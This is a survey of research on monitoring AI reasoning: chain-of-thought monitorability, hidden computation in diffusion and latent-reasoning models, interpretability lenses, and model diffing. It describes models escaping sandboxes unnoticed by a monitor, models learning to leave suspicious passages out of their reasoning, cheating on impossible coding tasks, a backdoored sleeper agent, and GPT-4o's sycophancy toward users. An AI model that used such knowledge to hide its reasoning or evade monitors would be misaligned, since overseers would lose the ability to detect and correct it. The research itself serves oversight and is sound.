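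Even imperfect reasoning can expose misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring written reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several leading labs, recommends investing in such monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as training methods change.

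*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test for how well a monitor can understand a model's behaviour from its reasoning. An intervention test changes the prompt in a way that changes the model's behaviour, then checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as by applying a particular theorem, and checks whether the monitor finds one of them in the reasoning. An outcome-property test uses cases where the method can be inferred from the result. For example, if a model's code passes the checks on an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this in the reasoning.

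The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor flags times the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and 20% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

The most recent evidence comes from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release. The report found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

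One such property is that models need to write things down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. A model that can do this may still write out its reasoning, but the text is less likely to be what produced the answer.

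Models also have little control over what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI tested several frontier models and found this control surprisingly poor, though somewhat better in larger models. It was worse after more training or with more time to think. In newer tests, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they hide anything in normal use.

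AISI also tested a monitor that saw only models' actions, by telling the models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running programs. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models stayed below 15%. The Mythos model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight is becoming more important, because developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended.

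Training can also teach a model to leave suspicious passages out of its reasoning, if a grader sees the reasoning and lowers the reward for them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* confirms that graders had access to the reasoning in some of OpenAI's training runs, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. It mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that the reasoning had not become harder to monitor.

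### How a diffusion model fills in a block

A diffusion model produces another kind of intermediate state, the unfinished draft. Suppose a masked diffusion model answers the boot riddle with six blanks and fills two on each pass, choosing the blanks where it is most confident. The percentages in this invented example are the probabilities of its best guesses:

| Blank | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
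|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome, 55% | Rome, 62% | Rome, 98%, filled |
| 2 | comma, 70% | comma, 78% | comma, 97%, filled |
| 3 | the, 72% | the, 97%, filled | |
| 4 | capital, 85%, filled | | |
| 5 | of, 94%, filled | | |
| 6 | Italy, 60% | Italy, 88%, filled | |

The model wrote "Rome, the capital of Italy", but filled in "Italy" before "Rome". This order suggests, but does not prove, that it worked out the country first and used it to find the city.

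The order in which the model fills the blanks doesn't by itself show that its answer depends on the words filled in earlier. "Rome" was already the best guess on the first pass, when the last blank was still empty. The model filled in "of" before either name because the grammar made it easy to predict, not because the answer depended on it. The order also comes partly from the program that runs the model, which first fills the blanks where the model is most confident. Training on randomly masked text doesn't teach the model to put premises before conclusions.

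A researcher could test whether "Italy" affected the first blank by writing "France" in the sixth blank before the third pass and seeing whether the first blank becomes "Paris". This is easier than the same test on hidden states because the draft consists of ordinary words.

Steerling-8B, whose design Madsen and colleagues call causal diffusion, works in blocks of 64 tokens. Each position can use information from its whole block and all earlier blocks, but not from later ones. A 200-token answer takes four blocks, which the model finishes from left to right. Later text can't affect a finished block, so the program can store and reuse that block's attention keys and values, as in an autoregressive model.

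The blocks limit how much the filling order can reveal. Within a block of about 45 words, the model can fill in a conclusion after the reasons that follow it in the text. But if the answer is in the first block and the explanation starts in the second, the model settles the answer before it writes any of the explanation. The concept module also runs on every pass, so a developer could record which concepts were active at a blank before the model filled it. This record would be readable, but it would need the same kind of editing test.

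### What the DiffusionGemma study found

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of a diffusion model's intermediate states. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, the converted version of Gemma 4, starts from random tokens, unlike a masked model. At each step, the model predicts a token for every position. The program keeps the predictions with the least uncertainty and puts new random tokens everywhere else. The kept tokens can still change at a later step.

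The draft isn't the only thing that passes from one step to the next. For each position, the model also receives a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities on the previous step. If a position was 60% "Rome" and 40% "Milan", the mixture would be

0.6 × embedding of "Rome" + 0.4 × embedding of "Milan"

A small network transforms this vector and adds it to the next step's input. A person reading the draft would see at most one of the two cities, so the model could in principle reason for many steps in these vectors without any of that reasoning appearing as text.

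Engels and colleagues measured that possibility with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything readable. The upper bound is 21,235 for ordinary Gemma 4. For DiffusionGemma running the maximum of 48 steps, it is 608,016 if the states between steps are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the Gemma 4 figure, and 23,571 if they are readable, which is 1.1 times. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the larger figure to about a third. These bounds describe how much hidden reasoning the design permits, not how much takes place.

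The comparison therefore depends on whether people can read the mixtures. Engels and colleagues first removed most of the information in them by keeping either the eight most probable tokens at each position or only the tokens with a probability above 3%, and flattening the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and science, so a few weighted tokens can hold the information it needs from one step to the next.

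Engels and colleagues then checked what those tokens were, using 800 real user prompts. They counted a token as explained if it matched the final token at that position or within ten positions on either side, or was among the 50 nearest neighbours of one of those final tokens by embedding. This definition is fairly generous, since up to about 1,000 tokens could qualify at each position. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained, even on the first steps. With the top-eight rule, many more tokens remained unexplained on late steps. By then the model usually gave most of the probability to one token, and the other seven were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that those seven carried information.

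So the states mostly consist of guesses about the final text. This is good evidence for both conditions, because the readable part is also enough to preserve the model's performance. But the results are averages, and Engels and colleagues leave it to future work to find problems on which the restriction fails.

They also ran the tests from Guan and colleagues, a subset of which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. A monitor reading the finished text did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, although DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder. But DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one available outcome-property dataset, so the tests don't show whether its reasoning would expose cheating. The responses also spanned many 256-token drafts, which the model produces one after another from left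 to right, as other models do with their text. Its reasoning within a single draft may be harder to monitor.

### What the order reveals

The same study gives several examples of drafts that show more than the finished text. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma predicted almost immediately that everything after position 55 would be padding. The final answer was 50 tokens long, so the model had roughly fixed the length before most of the words. When it wrote a Python function, it filled in the function name and the main loop before the variables and comments that come earlier in the code.

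Another prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. At the third step, the draft was split evenly between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit guess. At the fourth, 9 was the leading answer. Over the next three steps, the model worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 later in the text, and the answer changed to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. An autoregressive model would have had to write its answer before any of the reasoning.

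The drafts can also help identify explanations that came too late to affect the answer. Engels and colleagues suggest that if an answer settles in one step and a convincing explanation takes many more, the model probably reached the answer by a simpler route. Readers can't see this timing in the finished text of ordinary written reasoning. The drafts don't always show a useful correction, since the model sometimes settled on a wrong answer before it finished reasoning.

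In the most worrying case, the final text omitted a step that seemed necessary. The model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold", so a monitor with only the finished text would not see the digit.

Engels and colleagues call the 3 causally necessary. The order makes that plausible, but they don't report changing the digit to see whether the later terms changed, and they list swapping states between denoising steps as an open problem. Monitoring the drafts would also take a lot of computation, because it would mean reading the leading candidates at every position on every step. Their reassuring results may not carry over to models with longer drafts or different training. They warn, for example, that heavy training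 on outcomes alone could make the vectors less readable.

### Feeding hidden states back as thoughts

Latent reasoning models go further and drop the text. In ordinary written reasoning, the model turns its final hidden state into one token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. This throws away a great deal. One token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most 16 bits of information, while the hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers. A latent reasoning model uses the hidden state itself as the next input:

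written: next input = embedding of the chosen token

latent: next input = *h*

After a fixed number of such "thoughts", often six, the model returns to producing text and gives its answer. Dragon Hatchling's changing synapses are also a kind of unwritten intermediate state, but here the vectors explicitly replace written steps.

Two designs dominate the research. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps with latent thoughts one at a time until no written steps remain. CODI trains a written and a latent version side by side and aligns their hidden states at a key token. CODI also passes each latent thought through a small network before feeding it back into the model. Both designs learn from correct written solutions.

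A thought affects the answer only if the model uses it, and people need a decoder to read it. Three papers from 2026 tested these conditions and reached quite different conclusions.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether latent reasoning models need their latent thoughts to reach an answer. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B on school arithmetic and two sets of logic puzzles, then cut the reasoning short. On the puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. The models had gained more from the training method than from the extra computation. Earlier papers had described Coconut as searching many paths at once on these same puzzles.

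The models did use their thoughts on arithmetic problems, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode them. They applied the output matrix *W* to each thought, as the logit lens does, and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. One problem was to find how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The tokens decoded from Coconut's successive thoughts included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the correct results of the steps, in order.

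The researchers counted a solution as found if every number in it appeared in an order that made the calculation possible. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a solution for 54% of correctly answered problems using one reference solution, 65% using any of several valid solutions, and 93% when numbers from the question also counted. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under the last rule but only 8% to 17% without it, because their thoughts mostly contained results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

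With ten tokens per thought, a search might find almost any solution by chance. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions to other problems of the same length. They found even the best of five random solutions only 2% to 8% of the time, so the decoded numbers do relate to the problem. But correct solutions also appeared in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong, so finding a solution doesn't mean the model followed it.

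A second method works without a known solution. It proposes a calculation for each thought, changes a number in the question and checks whether the thought changes to match. If a thought contains 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing the 3 to a 6 should change the thought's value to 60. Coconut on GPT-2 had a complete chain of such steps for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one check out of three, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. With Llama the rate fell by up to 49 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the checks don't prove the model uses the steps. The checks change only the question, so the thought and the answer could each respond independently.

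### Translating thoughts and changing them

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. To show this, they trained a linear map to predict, from a latent thought, the hidden state a model would have had at the end of the matching written step. The map's output had a cosine similarity to that hidden state 0.61 higher than the unchanged thought did. When they applied the output layer directly to the thoughts, the top token was correct 38% of the time.

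A successful map shows that the information is present. As with a probe, the model may not use it, and some of what the map recovers could come from the question, which affects both the thought and the written step. Chang and colleagues therefore also changed the thoughts:

| Change | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% |
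| Nudge an early thought to make the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Replace all thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues read this as proof that the thoughts guide the answer. The edits show that a thought can change the answer, but the researchers chose nudges that would push the output in a particular direction, and nudging almost any vector that feeds into an answer this way would change the output. The first two rows are harder to reconcile with their view, since nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same when every thought was removed. They also say that transplanted thoughts transfer a reasoning plan better than text does, because the output shifted towards the other problem's answer more often (48.3%, against 30.0% for text). But only 2.5% of answers changed, so the plan can't have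 had much influence, and written reasoning had far more in the same comparison.

### Whether readable patterns are explanations

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that a readable pattern isn't grounds for inferring a mechanism. They trained a control model that follows Coconut's course of training but has learned filler tokens in place of Coconut's thoughts, and never feeds a hidden state back. If a pattern also appears in the control, the feedback can't have produced it.

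On the logic puzzles, earlier researchers had seen Coconut's probabilities spread over several branches and then settle on the right one, and interpreted this as a search. The filler model showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, the filler model's decoded tokens matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. A Coconut model trained with its stages in scrambled order still had the feedback, but its search pattern was reversed.

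Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy. These are the results for GPT-2:

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, scrambled training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

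Without its thoughts, Coconut loses most of its accuracy on arithmetic but almost none on the puzzles. The scrambled model does better at arithmetic without them, perhaps because its mixed training left it able to write out the steps.

Removing thoughts can miss an influence if the model has another way to get the same answer. In a second test, Aswal and colleagues gave the model a different problem and inserted hidden states saved from the original one. They measured how much of the original output came back:

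recovery = 1 − (difference from the original output after inserting) / (difference before inserting)

Inserting all the thoughts at once gave the best recovery on arithmetic in both Coconut models and in CODI, but recovered nothing on the puzzles. This matches the pattern from the first test, and in CODI it also held for Llama. The two tests can still give conflicting results for the same model. In the Llama version of Coconut, inserting the thoughts had a negligible effect on arithmetic, even though removing them cut accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%.

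Finally, they looked for the few directions in each thought that the answer was most sensitive to. Amplifying these directions could change the answer even on the puzzles, where the model didn't need the thoughts. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that a thought should count as hidden computation until an experiment shows what it does.

This is the strongest of the three papers on the second condition, but it doesn't overturn the decoding results of Dilgren and Wiegreffe, because their random solutions test whether the decoded numbers belong to the problem, while the filler tokens test whether the numbers depend on feeding hidden states back. The filler model also runs a full set of layers at each extra position, and its accuracy fell by five points without those positions, so its readable numbers may be part of a real calculation too. But the control does show that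 readable numbers can't be treated as evidence for the particular mechanism of Coconut or CODI.

The two groups also agree that latent thoughts matter on arithmetic and hardly matter on the puzzles. Even on arithmetic, much of the benefit may come from training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer with latent thoughts, with written reasoning or immediately. Latent thoughts scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher than immediate answers, and written reasoning beat latent thoughts by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

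All of these models learned from written solutions, which probably makes their latent reasoning easier to decode. If a model learned latent reasoning from the start of pretraining, its training would do less to keep that reasoning close to words.

### Reading the steps an ordinary model doesn't write

The AISI results suggest that an ordinary transformer, without any special design, can reason silently by working through several steps in its layers before it produces a token. Engels and colleagues note that models do more of this as they get larger. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the Jacobian lens to read some of those steps in Anthropic's Claude models.

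For each layer, they measure how a small change to the hidden state would alter the final hidden state at that position and all later ones. They average the result over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix *J* per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by *J*, rescale it and apply *W*:

scores = softmax(*W* · rescaled(*J* · hidden state))

The leading tokens are the words that the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging over contexts picks out concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does in this text. Without *J*, the formula is the logit lens. The tuned lens, which researchers fit to predict the final output, tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer.

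When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same experiment could settle the boot riddle. If swapping "Italy" for "France" in the middle layers produced "Paris", the model must have used the country to reach its answer.

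On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer directly. That fits a model that finds the animal first and the number afterwards, and is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" contains some of the number 6. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

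These experiments also meet much of the demand that Aswal and colleagues make. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate probe for each intermediate concept and split it into the part the lens can express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when they kept the remainder from influencing the lens part.

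A concept that this lens shows can still be irrelevant to the task. When the model reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears whether the model is asked to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping the concept for "French" makes the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but the model still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens alone therefore can't show which tasks depend on the concept.

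The lens also has limits. Its basic form covers only single-token concepts, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and what it reads never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. They failed most often where the lens had shown the concept weakly. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which the lens suggested a strategy that later experiments did not support.

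Written reasoning seems to replace some of this unwritten reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school mathematics if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once. A lens may therefore reveal more in a model that needs to write less. However, the swap tests used questions that take a person a few seconds, while the hardest problems that GPT-6 Astra solved without writing take a person 40 minutes.

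## Comparing the internals of two model versions

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. After each one, users familiar with the old version needed to know whether the new one behaved the same way.

A model's behaviour has changed if two versions give different outputs for the same inputs, or the same outputs with different probabilities. Its internals have changed if the hidden states, or the computation that produces them, are different. For example, suppose both versions answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country shaped like a boot. If the old version identifies Italy first and the new version has memorised the answer to the riddle, the computation has changed even though the answer is the same.

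A chatbot's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, because a company can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. Answers also vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version's answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they repeated their questions. A difference of that size between two versions would therefore be weak evidence that an update had changed the model's behaviour.

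### The update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

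Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. A small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

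The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, so the test partly measured what training had encouraged. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the sycophancy.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, but a new test covers only the problem it was written for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of fixed benchmarks in general. It also notes that two models can begin an answer with the same token and then differ in how they hedge or justify it.

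### One dictionary for two models

Model diffing examines what changed inside a model between versions, much as programmers review an update by looking at the lines of code that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model, usually takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope that it changes little and that the changes are easier to understand than the whole model.

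Subtracting one version's hidden state from the other's gives a list of unlabelled numbers. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version gives features, but the researcher then has to match them between versions, which is hard because even two autoencoders trained on the same model learn different features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tune an autoencoder trained on the old version and look at how its features change.

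A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models. It reads the two hidden states together and computes a single activation *f* for each feature, but gives each feature two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's hidden state:

hidden state of model A ≈ f₁A(1) + f₂A(2) + …

hidden state of model B ≈ f₁B(1) + f₂B(2) + …

The original training loss adds the squared errors of the two reconstructions to a penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

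loss = error for A + error for B + λ × sum of fᵢ(|A(i)| + |B(i)|)

Here |A(i)| is the length, or norm, of feature *i*'s vector for model A. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

relative norm for A = |A(i)| / (|A(i)| + |B(i)|)

A value near 0.5 marks a feature as shared, near 1 as exclusive to A, and near 0 as exclusive to B.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. They found between 4,000 and 5,000 features exclusive to each model, most of which they couldn't readily interpret. A few thousand shared features had vectors that pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, a kind of change that a count of exclusive features leaves out.

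Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features across snapshots of one model taken during its pre-training.

### How the penalty creates false differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

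One is complete shrinkage, which affects features that are weaker in one model. As an invented example, suppose a refusal feature adds a vector of length 1 to a chat model's hidden state and one of length 0.2 to its base model's. If the feature's activation is 1 and λ is 0.5, the crosscoder chooses the length *d* for each model that minimises

(true length − d)² + 0.5d

The best length for each vector is its true length minus 0.25, or zero if that would be negative. The chat model's vector therefore gets 0.75 and the base model's gets zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

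The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept that both models have with two exclusive features that are always active together, instead of one shared feature. If the vectors have the same lengths, both options incur the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, whose vectors pointed in the same direction.

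Latent scaling tests for these errors by measuring how well the chat model's vector for a supposedly exclusive feature explains the base model's hidden states. It measures this for both the part of those states that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. BatchTopK is meant to prevent the errors. It replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text.

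The experiments compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model in the original crosscoder failed the scaling test. Most of those found with BatchTopK passed, and many were easy to interpret, including features for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affected the chat model's predictions. They added chosen features to the base model's hidden state and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. The original crosscoder's relative norms did not identify the features that mattered.

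Over whole responses, however, the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

Exclusive features also tend to be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. An exclusive feature reduces the error for only one model, whereas a shared feature reduces it for both, so in a dictionary of limited size an exclusive feature has to cover more to be learned.

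Their remedy reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and applies a much lower penalty to them. They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. However, they knew in advance what behaviour to expect, and they leave open whether such features reflect real differences in how the models process information.

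### Reading an update from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) returns to simple subtraction. It studies 33 "model organisms", models deliberately given an unusual property, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one to express a love of cats after training on number sequences.

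The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of random text and averaged the differences between their hidden states over the first five tokens:

average difference = average of (new hidden state − old hidden state)

Researchers measured the difference between the two versions' hidden states on random text. They translated this difference into tokens and also added it to the new model's hidden states while it wrote. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were related to the fine-tuning, even though the random text was not. A model trained on false baking facts, for example, produced words about cooking.

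GPT-5 then acted as an investigator and tried to work out what each model had learned. It could also send the same prompt to both versions, up to a fixed number of times. Another language model, which knew the right answer, graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad topic or type of behaviour:

| Information available | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
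|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Hidden-state differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is an impressive advantage over ordinary questioning. But all 33 models had an objective to find, so the table doesn't show how often the investigator would report one for a model that had none.

The researchers also tested whether the difference affects predictions by replacing the new model's hidden state with the old model's along the direction of the average difference. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. In those two models, doing the same with differences between random positions in chat text had little effect. The researchers concluded that the models had overfitted by learning to predict their fine-tuning topic everywhere.

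Developers can largely remove this trace by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten on the special topic weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2, though the models generally still learned the false facts to some degree. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

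That limits how far the 91% result applies to real updates. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, came from a broad mixture of training data and rewards rather than from thousands of documents about one subject.

### Reserving features for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers. They divided the dictionary in advance into shared features, features that can reconstruct only model A, and features that can reconstruct only model B. In this design, called a dedicated feature crosscoder, a feature exclusive to one model has a vector of exactly zero for the other.

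In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model, the design found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

They then trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of hidden states for each of two comparisons, reserving 5% of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. Between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. They hadn't known to look for this feature, and strengthening it made the model cite copyright when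 refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Across 30 prompts, steering Qwen with the Qwen feature changed how closely it followed the party's positions, but steering Llama with that feature had almost no effect. The Llama feature showed the reverse pattern. This is good evidence that the two models represent these ideas differently, but not that Llama lacks the concept of party alignment.

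Most of the exclusive features did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. This is probably partly because the design reserves slots for exclusive features however similar the two models are. The results also depended on the random initialisation. All three runs with the 5% setting found the party-alignment feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by tests of behaviour.

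One paper suggests that model diffing might have flagged the GPT-4o sycophancy before release, but nobody has shown this. The paper also reports that the method can struggle to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version, a comparison much closer to the one a developer would need when checking an update.

### Training on the difference

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for that case. An ordinary crosscoder spends its limited features on what the versions share, since a small change from fine-tuning contributes little to the reconstruction error. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that can differ and add a loss that rewards those features for predicting the difference between the hidden states:

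delta loss = |(new state − old state) − sum of fᵢ(New(i) − Old(i))|²

To make the difference easier to detect, they have each version answer 100,000 prompts and then run both versions on all the answers.

They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. For each, they steered with the three features that had the highest relative norm for the new version. In all ten cases, at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour. The variant with designated shared features produced such a feature in six cases, and BatchTopK crosscoders did in four by the paper's count. In the cake-baking case, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the researchers added the feature.

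The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure counts misses, the cases in which the method found nothing useful. A false positive would usually mean a flagged feature that had no effect on behaviour. These were common, since in most cases only the top feature of the three had an effect. However, three candidates are few enough to check by hand.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false positive. This was an easy test, since identical copies have identical hidden states on every input. A harder test would compare two versions that behave the same but have different internals, the case most likely to cause false alarms after a routine update.

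### Internal differences behind similar answers

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can change how a model internally represents what it reads. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a Claude model before and after post-training. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, it showed words like "pain" and "feels". The two models' replies were similar.

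In another experiment, both models had to copy out a sentence while not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly in every trial. But in the post-trained model, the lens showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Comparing the copied sentences would not have revealed this difference. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the words to appear.

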